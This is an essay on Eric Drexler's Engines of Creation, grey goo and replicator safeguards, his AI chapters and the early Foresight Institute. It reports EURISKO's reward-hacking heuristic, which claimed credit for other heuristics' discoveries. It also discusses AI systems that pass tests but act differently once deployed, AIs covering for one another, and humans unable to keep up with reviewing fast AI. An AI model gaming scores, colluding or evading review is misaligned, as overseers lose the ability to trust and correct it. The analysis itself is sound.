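# Eric Drexler's Engines of Creation and the Foresight Institute, 1986–1999

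## Molecular assemblers and the "grey goo" danger, 1981–1986

K. Eric Drexler is an American engineer who proposed in the 1980s that people would learn to manufacture things by controlling the position of individual atoms. This is usually called molecular nanotechnology, and it is much narrower than nanotechnology in general, which covers any work at the scale of billionths of a metre. The EA Forum's short reference entry, *Eric Drexler*, lists his two main books as *Engines of Creation* (1986), a popular introduction, and *Nanosystems*, a graduate-level survey that grew out of his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 1986 he also founded the Foresight Institute with Christine Peterson to prepare for the technology. He expected it to bring great wealth and medicine that could repair single cells, but he also thought it could wipe out life on Earth. The best-known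 version of that fear, "grey goo", comes from a few paragraphs of the 1986 book.

### The 1981 paper

Five years before the book, Drexler (1981) made the technical case in *Molecular engineering*, a four-page paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It began with a limit on making things smaller. The physicist Richard Feynman had suggested in 1959 that machines could build smaller machines, which could build still smaller ones, down towards the molecular level. Chip makers had also worked from large to small, but they still handled atoms in bulk, and once a device is small enough, the graininess of matter shows up as defects. Drexler proposed starting instead with the molecular machinery of living cells, whose parts are already exact to the atom.

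Drexler compared those parts to the contents of a machine shop. Collagen serves as cable, microtubules serve as struts, and the rotary motor of a bacterium's tail turns a drive shaft. The ribosome, which strings amino acids together into proteins, is a production line, and the genes are its control tape. Ribosomes also assemble themselves. More than 50 different protein molecules come together in solution, in a test tube as well as in a cell, because their surfaces fit. So an engineer who could design new proteins would not need microscopic tools to assemble them.

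From there the path has two stages. Bacteria can already produce a new protein from a synthetic gene, so the first machines would be made of designed proteins. They would hold reacting molecules in the right position, force a bond to form or break, and check the result. Heat makes molecules jiggle, but by less than the distance between neighbouring atoms, so the machines could still reach the right atoms. Protein machines need water and mild temperatures, which limits what they can make, so Drexler proposed using them to build a second generation of machines out of rigid, densely bonded material. These could work in a near-vacuum, or in great heat or cold, with molecular fragments too reactive to survive in water.

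The obvious objection in 1981 was that nobody knew how to design a protein. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids whose shape largely determines what it does, and chemists could not predict the shape from the sequence. Drexler replied in the paper that chemists were studying natural proteins, which had not evolved to fold predictably. A mutation that weakens a fold can persist as long as the protein still folds and lasts long enough to do its job, so natural proteins drift towards the edge of instability. An engineer can choose sequences that fold predictably. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has some 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences, so if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, there would still be 10⁶⁰⁰ that did.

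Drexler seems to have been right that protein design can run ahead of the prediction of natural folds. In a 1988 note he cited alpha-4, a small protein that other researchers had designed from first principles. It was much more stable than natural proteins of similar size (22 kilocalories per mole, against 4 to 9), and predicting natural folds was still an unsolved problem. In *Protein design revolution points toward advanced nanotechnology*, the Foresight Institute later called work at the University of Pennsylvania a decisive demonstration of the 1981 proposal. The institute is not a neutral judge of its founder, and its verdict is broader than the claim about design and prediction.

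Drexler had less evidence for the second generation of machines. He wrote that a sceptic would have to maintain one of three things: that protein design will stay out of reach indefinitely, that proteins cannot make up complex machines, or that protein machines cannot build non-protein ones. Alpha-4 counts against the first claim and the cell against the second. He answered the third mostly with the achievements of organic chemistry and an argument from analogy, and he acknowledged this. We accept without proof that a zirconium clock would run, he observed, because it is close enough to clocks we know. It is much less clear that a dry, rigid machine handling reactive fragments is that close to an enzyme, and the chemist Richard Smalley later attacked the idea on roughly this point. Contrary Research's *The Prospects of Molecular Manufacturing* quotes Drexler as saying in 2022 that people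 were still "building tools that will enable us to build tools".

Drexler did deal well with the tempting objection that if such machines were possible and useful, organisms would already have them. He replied that by the same reasoning, bone would be a better structural material than graphite composite, and the wheel would be useless. Evolution can produce only designs it can reach through small steps, so organisms may lack useful ones.

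### Assemblers and replicators

Drexler's 1981 paper barely mentions self-copying machines. He remarked that automation could bring labour costs close to zero, and added in brackets that this included the labour of making more production equipment. He mentioned danger in only part of one sentence. But by 1985 he was lecturing widely about "replicating assemblers", according to Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey of the field. In *Engines of Creation*, self-replication became his main subject.

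An assembler is a proposed molecular machine that builds objects by placing reactive molecules exactly where its instructions direct. Freitas and Merkle liken it to an industrial robot because it holds a reactive group and moves it into position, controlling where and when each reaction happens. A replicator is a machine, here usually an assembler system, that can build copies of itself. Not every assembler is a replicator, since one that can make only gears cannot make another assembler. To copy itself, even a very versatile assembler needs complete instructions for its own construction, a way to read them, raw materials and a source of energy.

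The book's glossary also distinguishes two senses of "replicator." In the strict sense that students of evolution use, a replicator passes on changes that happen to it, as a gene does when it is copied. A rabbit replicates only in a looser sense, since its young do not inherit a notch in its ear. A machine could therefore copy itself without being able to evolve.

### Forecasting the machine but not the date

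Forecasts of technology have a poor record, and Drexler used much of chapters 1 to 3 to explain why anyone should believe one about machines that nobody could yet build. He starts from the premise that physical law determines what is possible, so a device that known physics and chemistry permit is possible whatever the experts of the day think. Whether people will build it depends on competition. In chapter 2 he describes technology as an evolutionary process in which designers produce variations and customers, companies and armies select among them. A firm or state that refuses a better device loses ground to a rival that adopts it, and over time this pushes technology towards the physical limits. The shortest version of the idea is on Edge's *Drexler's Law* page: "Physical technology evolves toward limits set by physical law." A second law follows, that any technology near those limits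 must build with atomic precision.

Drexler spoke in terms of decades and would not name a year, because the timing depends on money, luck, and which problems people solve first.

The part about physical limits seems to me-too-cautious critics' strongest ground to concede, since it needs only that the chemistry be right.

Competition is the weaker support because it gives people a reason to build what is useful and affordable, not everything that physics allows. Concorde flew for decades but left no successor in airline service.

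Drexler argues that engineering is easier to foresee than science because nobody can predict the content of a discovery without already having made it, whereas an engineer works from known laws. The engineer can also allow for ignorance by choosing designs whose success does not depend on the uncertain details, as in the protein argument of 1981. His example in chapter 3 is Leonardo da Vinci, who could sketch workable machines made of gears and bearings because he understood such parts, but who had no comparable grasp of the science that other inventions would need.

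This makes possible what Drexler called design-ahead, which means designing devices before the tools to build them exist. Engineers could simulate molecular machines on computers for years before anyone had an assembler. Once the first assembler worked, they could start building from finished plans, which could include plans for weapons, so the gap between the breakthrough and its consequences might be very short. Drexler insisted on preparing early largely because a society that waited for a working assembler before thinking about the dangers might have little time left to do so.

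### Thirty-six doublings

In chapter 4 Drexler asks how fast replicators could multiply. He imagines one made of about a billion atoms, floating in a bottle of chemicals. It places a million atoms a second, so it copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or a little under 17 minutes, which is roughly how long a bacterium takes in good conditions.

After 1,000 seconds there are two machines. Both then copy themselves, so there are four after 2,000 seconds and eight after 3,000. After *t* seconds the number is 2 raised to the power *t*/1,000. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which is enough for 36 doublings and produces 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, machines. If only the original machine made copies, the same ten hours would yield 36 new ones.

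Drexler calculates that the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two. His arithmetic is correct. A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so reaching a ton takes some 66 doublings, or 18 hours, and reaching the mass of the Earth takes about 138, or 38 hours.

The bottle runs dry long before then, as Drexler says. Copying needs atoms of the right kinds and energy to rearrange them, and growth stops when either runs out. Growth would usually slow down earlier, because the replicators in the middle of a solid clump have no material left to work on. Only the surface grows, and the doubling ends. To keep doubling, the machines have to scatter to fresh material.

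### Grey goo

In chapter 11, "Engines of Destruction", Drexler considers what could happen if replicators drew their chemicals from the living world instead of a bottle whose supply would run out. He begins by arguing that assemblers could build anything that ribosomes build, and many things that ribosomes cannot. Replicators containing assemblers could therefore, in principle, do whatever living things do and more.

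Drexler thought that even crude early replicators might beat highly evolved organisms, just as early transistor computers soon beat the most advanced vacuum-tube computers, because they would be built from better components. Artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of 1986 could crowd out real plants, and nothing could eat them. Tough artificial "bacteria" that could feed on almost anything might spread like pollen and, he wrote, "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". That timescale agrees with chapter 4. The biosphere weighs far more than a ton and far less than the Earth, so at one doubling every 1,000 seconds the copying alone would take between one and two days. Only machines that scatter, as pollen does, could keep up anything like that rate.

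Drexler called this the "gray goo problem", though the machines need be neither grey nor gooey. He liked the term because it conveys that something able to destroy all life might be less interesting than a single species of crabgrass. Such replicators would be superior in the evolutionary sense that they spread at the expense of everything else, but that would not make them valuable. People value a world of varied living things and ideas, and have no reason to give it up for replicators just because they spread faster. Freitas and Merkle, who quote the passage in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, prefer the name "global ecophagy", meaning the eating of the planet's living matter.

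Drexler concluded that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers". Engineers normally learn from failures, such as a bridge collapse, and build stronger designs afterwards. That works when the damage stays local and someone survives to study it. An escaped replicator that could copy itself using materials around it would multiply into billions of machines within hours. They would be too small to find and too numerous to destroy unless people had prepared a defence beforehand.

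The argument is fairly convincing that dangerous replicators are possible if assemblers are, but much less convincing that one would arise by accident. A replicator that lives on purified chemicals in a bottle cannot digest a leaf, find energy in a forest or survive the rain, and somebody would have to design all of those abilities into it. The transistor analogy overlooks this, because transistor computers did not have to feed themselves. The solar cell comparison is also doubtful, because a cell delivers electricity, while a plant has to turn sunlight into more plant. Drexler himself moved a long way towards this view in 2004.

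The "grey goo" passage later became famous, but it takes up only a few short paragraphs in a book of fifteen chapters. Drexler then turns immediately to artificial intelligence, and after that to what states might do with both AI and assemblers.

### Safeguards inside the machine

Drexler proposed preventing replicators from multiplying out of control instead of ruling them out. He suggested keeping early experiments in sealed laboratories and described protections that designers could build into the machines.

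One safeguard is to give each machine a counter that falls with every generation, so that copying stops when it reaches zero. A limit of 36 generations would halt the population in the bottle at about 69 billion, whatever the supply of chemicals. Another is to make the replicator depend on artificial "vitamins", substances that it needs for copying but cannot make itself or find in nature, so that a machine that escaped from its tank could not copy itself.

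Both protections have the same weakness because each machine builds them anew in its offspring. If a copying error disabled the counter, the defective line would outgrow all the others, and natural selection would act on the machines. Drexler's third safeguard was therefore to check the instructions for errors at every copying, so that a machine with damaged instructions fails to reproduce. In the glossary's terms, the machines would replicate like rabbits rather than like genes, and without inherited changes they could not evolve.

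Drexler's 1981 paper contains the arithmetic for judging whether this is feasible. He noted that some cells copy DNA with about one error in 10¹¹ units, and that checking reduces the final error rate to roughly the raw rate multiplied by the share of errors the check misses. If each of the 69 billion machines carried 100 million symbols of instructions (a figure chosen only for illustration), making them all would mean copying about 7 × 10¹⁸ symbols. At the cell's rate, that would produce some 70 million errors, ample raw material for evolution. A further check that missed only one error in 10¹¹ would reduce the expected number of errors in the whole population to less than 0.001. This calculation assumes that the copying and the check fail independently, so a shared design flaw would invalidate it. Even so, it supports Drexler's view that engineers could make accidental evolution extremely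 unlikely if they wanted to. The Foresight Institute built on the same kind of safeguard in its 1999 guidelines.

Safeguards depend on designers wanting to use them. Drexler thought accidents were the easier problem because practically everyone who works with replicators has an interest in preventing them. Designers can guard against accidents by adding one safeguard to another, but a thief or a hostile government will look for ways round them. Someone who steals a replicator may have the skill to remove its counter, and a state that develops its own can leave the counter out from the start. The gain might be great, since controllable replicators could quickly build an arsenal. Safeguards in one's own machines can't restrain machines designed by somebody else, so Drexler looked to external defences, above all the automated systems he called active shields.

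## Thinking machines and the plan for surviving them in the 1986 book

Drexler expected people to design active shields with the help of artificial intelligence (AI), but he also counted AI among the dangers. Chapter 5 of *Engines of Creation* describes the kind of AI he had in mind, and chapters 11 and 12 explain how people might survive its arrival.

### Technical and social AI

Drexler divides AI into technical AI, which has to understand the physical world, and social AI, which has to understand human minds. The most important form of technical AI is automated engineering, in which computer systems design hardware with little or no human help. A machine could design a better pump without social AI, but it would need social AI to pass the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation.

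He thought technical AI would matter more. A machine that can design engines, weapons and computers will change the world even if it is bad at conversation, and competition gives firms and armies a strong reason to pay for one. It might also come first, because the task is in some ways easier. A program can test a design against known physics, discard it and try another, thousands of times, but it has no similarly quick way to check whether it has understood a joke.

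Drexler also thought that a system able to mimic a person might have to be personlike, while an engineering system probably would not. He described a proposal called Agora, after the Greek marketplace, in which many small programs would sell one another services. Some would suggest changes to a design, and others would analyse those changes. Good designs could emerge from this trade without any single mind in charge, much as organisms emerge from evolution.

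### EURISKO

Drexler's main evidence that machines could invent things was EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford University. EURISKO used heuristics, or rules of thumb such as "look at extreme cases", to propose ideas. It then tested the ideas and scored each heuristic by how useful it had been. It could also change its heuristics and create new ones.

In 1981 Lenat used EURISKO to enter a national tournament of a space-war game, Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player designs a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. EURISKO prepared by simulating some 10,000 battles of two to thirty minutes each, according to George Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* (Alicia Patterson Foundation). Its fleet must have looked bizarre to the other players, Johnson writes, but it won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again.

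It is less clear how much of this was the program's doing. Lenat divided the credit "about 60/40% Lenat/Eurisko", in a quote reprinted by the Alicia Patterson Foundation, and added that neither could have won alone. EURISKO came up with the innovative designs, while Lenat saw the value of some that it had missed and caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of its time. A commenter on *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly* thinks even 40% is probably too generous, since Lenat was promoting his software. That is a guess about his motives, but even Lenat's own account limits what the win shows, because he was guiding the program and the game had fixed, written rules, which most engineering problems lack.

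EURISKO's work on microchips is closer to what Drexler needed because it produced a hardware design, though a small one. Lenat and his colleagues set the program to find new three-dimensional circuit elements. Exhaustive search turned up few useful designs, but when they added heuristics to guide the search, one that favoured symmetry led almost immediately to a tiny device that computed two logical functions at the same time.

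One of EURISKO's heuristics climbed nearly to the top of the scoring system without doing any useful work. It searched for valuable discoveries that other heuristics had made and added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat caught it because he was reading the output. Researchers now call it reward hacking when a system learns to raise its score without doing the job the score was supposed to measure.

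### A mind in a coffee mug

Because people might never work out the principles of thought, Drexler offered a second route: copying the brain's structure without understanding it. Just as a technician can duplicate a circuit board part by part without knowing what it computes, builders with molecular tools could map the brain's cells and connections and make an electronic counterpart for each. Living synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, change as a person learns, so Drexler imagined surrounding each artificial synapse with a tiny computer and assemblers that could rebuild it.

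Drexler expected such a device to run about a million times faster than a brain. Nerve signals travel at no more than about 100 metres a second, while signals in a wire can travel roughly a million times faster, and electronic switches respond far more quickly than synapses. He describes a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, full of cooling channels, that draws 15 megawatts and does a year of an engineer's work every ten seconds.

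Drexler's arithmetic holds up. A brain uses between 15 and 20 watts, and a million times the lower figure is 15 megawatts. Ten seconds at a millionfold speed is 10 million seconds of thought, or about 2,780 hours, close to the 2,920 an engineer would work in a year of eight-hour days without a day off. In an hour the block would do more than three centuries of such work. The cooling is also plausible. Drexler has three tons of water a minute carry off the heat, which would warm the water by about 72 degrees Celsius, from cool to nearly boiling. Through a pipe as wide as the mug, it would flow at about ten metres a second.

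The power figure assumes that each operation uses no more energy than it does in a brain, and no computer in 1986 came close to that. The speed figure assumes that the copy works like a brain, including the way it learns. A year of thought is a year of engineering only if thinking is what takes the time. An engineer who needs a month-long fatigue test on a turbine blade has to wait the month, however fast he thinks. Good simulations and small, quick experiments would help, and Drexler expected both, but the millionfold figure is best read as an upper limit for work that needs little testing.

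Computers and AI programs are products of engineering, so automated engineers could work on those too. Each improved system would help design the next, and Drexler expected this to bring "an explosion of capability". The statistician I. J. Good had made much the same argument in 1965. In Drexler's version, physical law limits the explosion. How sudden it would be depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. EURISKO does little to settle this, because it could rewrite its own rules but still needed Lenat's help.

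### Two threats

In chapter 11, Drexler put thinking machines beside replicators as a basic threat to human life. He argued that machines were evolving faster than people and seemed likely to surpass them within a few decades. Unless people learned to live with them safely, the future would be "both exciting and short". As with grey goo, the argument doesn't require the machines to be malicious.

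Drexler worried at least as much about what states might do with these technologies. Nuclear weapons can destroy an army and spread terror, but they can't directly occupy a country or rule its people. Assemblers and AI could do both, so an aggressive state might "seize and rule (or exterminate) even a nation of Gandhis".

Drexler argued that the same machines would change a government's relation to its own citizens. He compared states with dogs, which have evolved largely to please people because people decide which dogs breed. States have survived by being good at using people as workers, police and soldiers, so even a brutal government has had to keep enough of them alive and cooperative. If machines did all that work, governments would no longer face this restraint. In chapter 13 Drexler wrote that totalitarian states that needed neither workers nor soldiers "might well discard most of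 the population".

This threat needs only machines that can replace workers and soldiers, and assemblers are one way among several to get them.

### Redundancy and the bridge

Drexler thought a trustworthy AI could be built from imperfect parts. Engineers already make reliable systems from unreliable components by adding spares, and his example is a suspension bridge with more cables than it needs. The web edition notes an error in the example, so this version uses illustrative numbers. Suppose one sound cable can hold up the bridge, each cable has a 1 in 365 chance of snapping on any day, and a crew replaces broken cables overnight.

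If each cable snaps about once a year, a bridge with one cable falls about that often. With two cables, both have to snap on the same day, which happens about once in 365 × 365 days, or 365 years. With five, the expected wait is 365⁴ years, or nearly 18 billion, which is longer than the age of the universe. Each extra cable multiplies the expected life of the bridge by 365.

All of this depends on the cables failing independently. Suppose that on one day in 10,000 an earthquake snaps every cable at once. The two-cable bridge would then last about 25 years on average and the five-cable bridge about 27. The three extra cables add only two years, and a hundred more would add almost nothing.

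Because identical copies share the same flaws, Drexler asked for diversity of design as well as redundancy. For software, this meant having separate teams write programs for the same task. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of this idea using 27 programs that students had written separately to one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because different people find the same parts of a problem hard. Diversity still helps, but multiplying the programs' individual failure probabilities underestimates the chance that they will fail together.

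Drexler wanted checks within each AI system as well as between systems. Some parts of a mind make shaky guesses and other parts reject most of them, and he compared the parts that reject ideas on ethical grounds to a conscience. He also cited a proposal by William Kornfeld and Carl Hewitt of MIT to model AI programs on the scientific community, with its competing proposers, supporters and critics. His model for checks between systems was constitutional government, with people using intelligent machines "to check and balance one another". Such machines would think a million times faster than people, so they would also have more time for second thoughts.

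Drexler concluded from this that AI systems could be made trustworthy, "at least by human standards". That is a fairly low standard for something so much faster than a human. Checks and balances also work partly because the officials who check one another have different interests and citizens can follow what they do. Several AI systems that had learned the same bad habit, or that gained by covering for one another, could all fail at once, as in the example of the bridge in the earthquake.

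### Why not stop?

Drexler devotes much of chapter 12 to explaining why he thought people could not avoid these dangers by refusing to build the machines. He argued that a researcher who abstains leaves the work to others, and that a ban in one country lets countries without one take the lead. Since popular movements have power only where the people do, the most they could achieve is to give the lead to a more repressive state. He called this unilateral disarmament in a situation where resistance can't work.

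He took a verifiable worldwide ban more seriously, but gave two reasons why it would be much harder than banning nuclear weapons. First, bombs require particular isotopes of rare metals, so a treaty can specify what is banned. Biochemistry leads to nanotechnology, and ordinary computing to AI, in small steps that each bring medical, military or commercial benefits, with no natural place to stop. Second, reactors are large, but replicators would be microscopic and software is intangible, so no inspector could be sure that "some hacker in a basement" wasn't close to a breakthrough. Enforcing a ban by conquest would mean occupying nuclear-armed states, and the world would then have to trust the conqueror.

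The first reason has held up better than the second. The most capable AI systems have been developed in very large data centres, which use a lot of power and are hard to hide. A limit on the largest projects would therefore be easier to verify than Drexler supposed, though it would do little about software that already exists. Drexler did want "selective, intelligently targeted delay" to hold back particular threats until defences were ready.

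Drexler also rejected a secret crash programme by the democracies, because the Soviet Union would find out and might attack while it still could. He did not expect a balance of power to hold, since with fast replicators or advanced AI "a lag of a single day could be fatal". He thought joint development with the Soviets was less far-fetched than it sounds. The two countries had flown a joint space mission in the 1970s, and verifying an arms treaty would require each side to inspect the other's laboratories so closely that they might as well work together. But even if joint development kept the two sides equal, either could still win by attacking first, like two gunmen facing each other with drawn weapons.

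### The leading force and its laboratories

The remaining strategy was to develop assemblers first and use them responsibly. Drexler calls whichever organisation or group of states does so first the leading force, and he hoped it would be the democracies acting together. Even the leading force will face a period in which the threat is possible and the defence isn't ready, however much design-ahead people have done. A dangerous replicator is far simpler to design than a system that can stop it, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system, and the defence itself has to be made with assemblers.

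To get through that period, the leading force would keep the underlying technology to itself and hand out limited assemblers, which make houses, computers or toothbrushes but cannot be reprogrammed without special equipment. People who already had the goods would have less reason to steal the technology or develop it themselves. The leading force could also destroy the records of how it made the first assemblers. Drexler admitted that these measures would only buy time, and that stopping independent work for good would take totalitarian policing, which he called "a cure roughly as dangerous as the disease".

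Drexler proposed sealed laboratories for scientists and engineers, who would still need assemblers they could program freely. Each lab would be about the size of a thumb and plug into a computer. As the user moved a simulated assembler arm on the screen, a real arm inside the device would move atoms. The working space would be no wider than a human hair but would hold millions of assemblers. Around it would be layers of sensors, a charge to burn the contents if anything broke through, and a shell of diamond composite to contain the fire. Only information could leave the lab. After a public review, limited assemblers could make the safe inventions for everyone.

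Drexler says that people could use these sealed laboratories to build and test "even voracious replicators, in complete safety". The laboratory would contain the replicator, but the user could still leave with the design. Nobody could build the replicator with a limited assembler, but any group that later developed its own assemblers could start with a tested weapon design. Hobbyists using these laboratories might therefore prepare the attack as quickly as the defence.

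### Active shields

The time gained would go into developing active shields, automated defences that Drexler compares to white blood cells. Engineers, hobbyists and automated engineering systems would pit threats against shields inside sealed laboratories, much as EURISKO had pitted fleets against one another. The best designs would then be tested at Earthlike sites in space. If AI engineers worked a million times faster than people, one year would yield "a million years' worth of engineering advance", perhaps enough to prepare for every threat that physics allows.

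Drexler also had a political reason for liking automatic shields. An automatic defence in space that fired only at mass launches of missiles, and could not tell whose they were, would protect both sides without threatening either. If shields against replicators worked the same way, rivals would have less reason to fear them.

As evidence that defence can succeed, Drexler points out that cells have held off viruses, and bodies have held off bacteria, through a billion years of arms race. The defender has the advantage of home ground and stockpiled resources. But Drexler grants that defences have often failed. A species can survive plagues that kill a great many of its members, but there is only one biosphere, so no others would remain if its defence failed.

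Drexler also makes the defender's task easier by assuming that the leading force will "ensure that no opponents are allowed to catch up", so that shields face only what somebody can assemble in secret. But in chapter 12 he wants that force to avoid threatening any government's control over its own territory. It's hard to see how it could do both, since a rival's laboratory would be on the rival's territory. And if a day's lag can be fatal, a rival that is falling behind has a reason to strike early. Drexler answers that opponents would "presumably see no advantage in attacking" a strong and unthreatening alliance, but his answer relies heavily on that presumption.

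The deeper problem is that trustworthy AI has to exist before the shield does. If an AI designer worked a million times faster than a human engineer, it would do more than 2,700 years' worth of further work in the day the engineer spent reviewing its designs. Other AI systems would have to do nearly all the checking, which works only if they don't share the designer's faults. Lenat could catch EURISKO's freeloading rule because he could keep up with the program. Drexler supports his claim that "AI systems can control AI systems" mainly by analogy with ideas and institutions that restrain one another, but people can keep up with those too.

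Drexler's partial reply is that people can test a design in a sealed laboratory without trusting whoever made it. Such tests would catch a shield that doesn't work, but they would be much less likely to catch one that works in every test and does something else once it is everywhere. A defence against replicators also wouldn't do much about an AI that gained power by persuading people or running their economy. His plan is therefore more convincing as an answer to replicators than to AI, because for AI it assumes success at the start.

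Drexler did not claim any of this was certain. He thought democracies were in more danger from sloth and incompetence than from evil, and he wanted better institutions for judging technical facts, including public hearings he called fact forums. As evidence that fallible people can manage dangerous machines, he noted that no nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident. That record is due partly to care and partly to luck. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which exploded.

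The AI systems of 2026 are neural networks that learned largely from human writing, which was neither of Drexler's routes. They could hold a conversation well before they could do much engineering. They also arrived without assemblers, though a commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI* says Drexler predicted in 1995 that assemblers would exist by 2026. *A Technical Review of Nanosystems* describes the last 30 years of progress towards assemblers as mixed.

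## The Foresight Institute, 1986–1999

Drexler's plan depended on people preparing for assemblers years before anyone could build one. He and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto, California, in 1986 to start that work. James Bennett, a co-founder of the American Rocket Company, joined them on the early board.

### Advisers and newsletters

The institute followed the model of the L5 Society, founded in 1975 by supporters of the physicist Gerard O'Neill's plan for orbiting colonies. Drexler had been active in L5 as a student. L5's members designed things nobody could yet build and recruited volunteers through a newsletter, and Foresight did much the same. The two groups also shared people, including Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College who had chaired L5 for years and became a Foresight adviser in 1988.

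The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Update No 4* (1988) names three other advisers: Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT; Stewart Brand, who created the *Whole Earth Catalog*; and the physicist Gerald Feinberg. In the same issue, Peterson reported that about fifty students had attended Drexler's ten-week nanotechnology course at Stanford. She also asked for volunteers for a BioArchive, which would freeze tissue from endangered species so that future machines could restore them. One suggestion was to drag a rake through the rainforest canopy from a helicopter and freeze the leaves without sorting them. In *Foresight Update No 10* (1990), the institute praised an Australian centre for starting similar work and was still trying to interest the large environmental groups.

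The newsletters covered AI mostly as a branch of computing. In 1988 Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who became one of Drexler's main allies, described experiments in which people retained about two bits a second, whether they were looking at pictures or listening to music. Over a lifetime that comes to a few hundred megabytes, and Merkle suggested that a machine with human abilities might need little more hardware than already existed, if people knew how to organise it. This was too optimistic, because the experiments measured how much people could recall, not how much computing the brain does to use what it remembers. In 1990 the newsletters covered a Japanese government plan for computers that would learn, and Drexler's and Mark Miller's work on programs that trade with one another, but neither item was about keeping such systems under control.

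### Fact forums

Drexler argued in chapter 13 of *Engines of Creation* that people can't choose well among technologies until they have settled the technical facts. Politicians and journalists hear experts on both sides and usually can't tell who is right. He proposed the fact forum, a public procedure based on due process in which each side hears the other's case, can answer it, and argues before referees with no stake in the result.

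The two sides would start by stating the factual claims they thought most important. Any claim that both accepted would stand. They would question each other about the rest in front of technically competent referees, who would then write down what the evidence showed and what remained uncertain. The forum would make no recommendations. It could decide whether a certain replicator could live on leaves, but would leave voters and governments to decide whether to allow it.

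The idea came from Kantrowitz, who proposed it in 1967. Journalists called it the "science court". In 1976 an American presidential task force recommended testing it, but it never became a regular part of government. *The Science Court Is Dead*, the introduction to a journal symposium held just over 25 years after his proposal, says that "the marketplace for social innovation" had largely rejected it. One likely reason is that a side that benefits from confusion has little to gain by taking part. Facts and values are also harder to separate than Drexler hoped, because how much evidence of safety is enough depends on what people stand to lose.

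### Hypertext publishing

A forum would be too slow and expensive for most disputes, so in chapter 14 Drexler proposed handling these through hypertext publishing, an electronic library in which any reader could attach criticism to a text and anyone who opened the text could find it. In print, a refutation may appear years later in a different journal, and many readers of the original never hear of it. Open criticism would also bring many worthless comments, so software would show each reader mainly comments from people that reader trusted.

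The institute first put its hopes in Xanadu, a hypertext system that Ted Nelson had been planning since the 1960s. In 1988 it reported that the software company Autodesk had arranged to acquire 80% of Xanadu's developer, and that Drexler's book had helped persuade Autodesk. The developers expected to release a product within 18 months. Seven years later, Wolf (1995), in *The Curse of Xanadu*, called Xanadu the "longest-running vaporware project in the history of computing". Its functions could be built, since Miller (1994), in *The Open Society and Its Media*, described a working system with links, stored versions of documents and filtering by reputation. By the mid-1990s, however, people were moving to the World Wide Web, which was simpler and free.

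The web lacked the feature Drexler cared about most, a way for readers of a page to find criticism of it. A critic could link to the page, but its readers wouldn't see the criticism unless the page's owner added a link back, which the owner might not want to do. According to the Foresight Institute's own history, Drexler called in June 1995 for people to add the missing functions to the web, and that November the institute's members planned work on back links and filters. The institute later promoted Crit, a program by Ka-Ping Yee that let readers attach comments to passages on other people's web pages. When a reader opened a page through Crit, the program fetched it and inserted the comments. Anyone who opened the page directly saw none of them. Critics therefore reached few readers, and with so few comments to see, most people had little reason to use Crit, so it never became a normal part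 of reading the web.

Peterson had far more success with the term "open source". In early 1998 the browser company Netscape announced that it would publish its source code, and programmers met in California to discuss how to win over other companies. They called such programs "free software", which many people took to mean software that cost nothing. Peterson suggested "open source" instead, and the group adopted it. Eric Raymond, who had led meetings in 1988 about adding hypertext publishing to an early computer network, attended. The term spread through the software industry within months and is probably the institute's most widely used contribution to the language.

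### The 1989 conference

The institute held its first research conference on 27–29 October 1989. Stanford's computer science department hosted the conference, and DuPont helped pay for it. An earthquake had struck the area ten days earlier, so the organisers moved most of the sessions from Stanford to a hotel in Palo Alto. The institute's later account, *1989*, puts attendance at 150 invited participants from three continents.

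Many of the speakers worked on things that already existed. Federico Capasso of Bell Labs described quantum transistors, John Foster of IBM showed images of atoms, and Tracy Handel of DuPont presented a protein that chemists had designed from scratch. Drexler presented a design for an assembler arm that would hold its tip in position to within 0.04 nanometres (one standard deviation), about a quarter the length of a bond between two carbon atoms.

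The final sessions covered the technology's possible consequences. Merkle discussed how to control self-copying machines, the economist Gordon Tullock discussed economic effects, and the political scientist Lester Milbrath asked whether society would be wise enough to use the technology well. Kantrowitz argued for keeping the research open instead of classifying it, which fits poorly with *Engines of Creation*, where the leading force keeps the underlying technology to itself. The full programme in the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Update No. 8* (1990) includes a talk by Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems on the future of computation, but none on the dangers of AI.

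### Garfinkel's critique

Simson Garfinkel, a journalist who had studied chemistry at MIT, told Stewart Brand in January 1990 that he didn't believe in nanotechnology. Brand, one of Foresight's advisers, invited him to explain why in *Whole Earth Review*. Garfinkel argued in *Critique of Nanotechnology* (1990) that Drexler treated atoms like the wooden balls and sticks of a model kit. Drexler replied in the same issue, and each then wrote a second piece.

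Garfinkel quoted the MIT chemist Robert Silby, who objected that molecules are not rigid but bend and vibrate. Drexler replied that this is true of every machine, and that what matters is the amount of vibration, which he had calculated. Garfinkel also pointed out that a lone atom would stick to a robot arm, and that pulling it off might take more energy than the machine had. Drexler answered that assemblers would mostly transfer small groups of atoms, using specialised tools that fitted a standard handle. He accepted Garfinkel's reasons why a machine could not find molecules by X-ray, but said that assemblers would not need to look for them. Binding sites like those in proteins would pick the right molecules out of a solution, and something like a conveyor belt would bring them to the arm.

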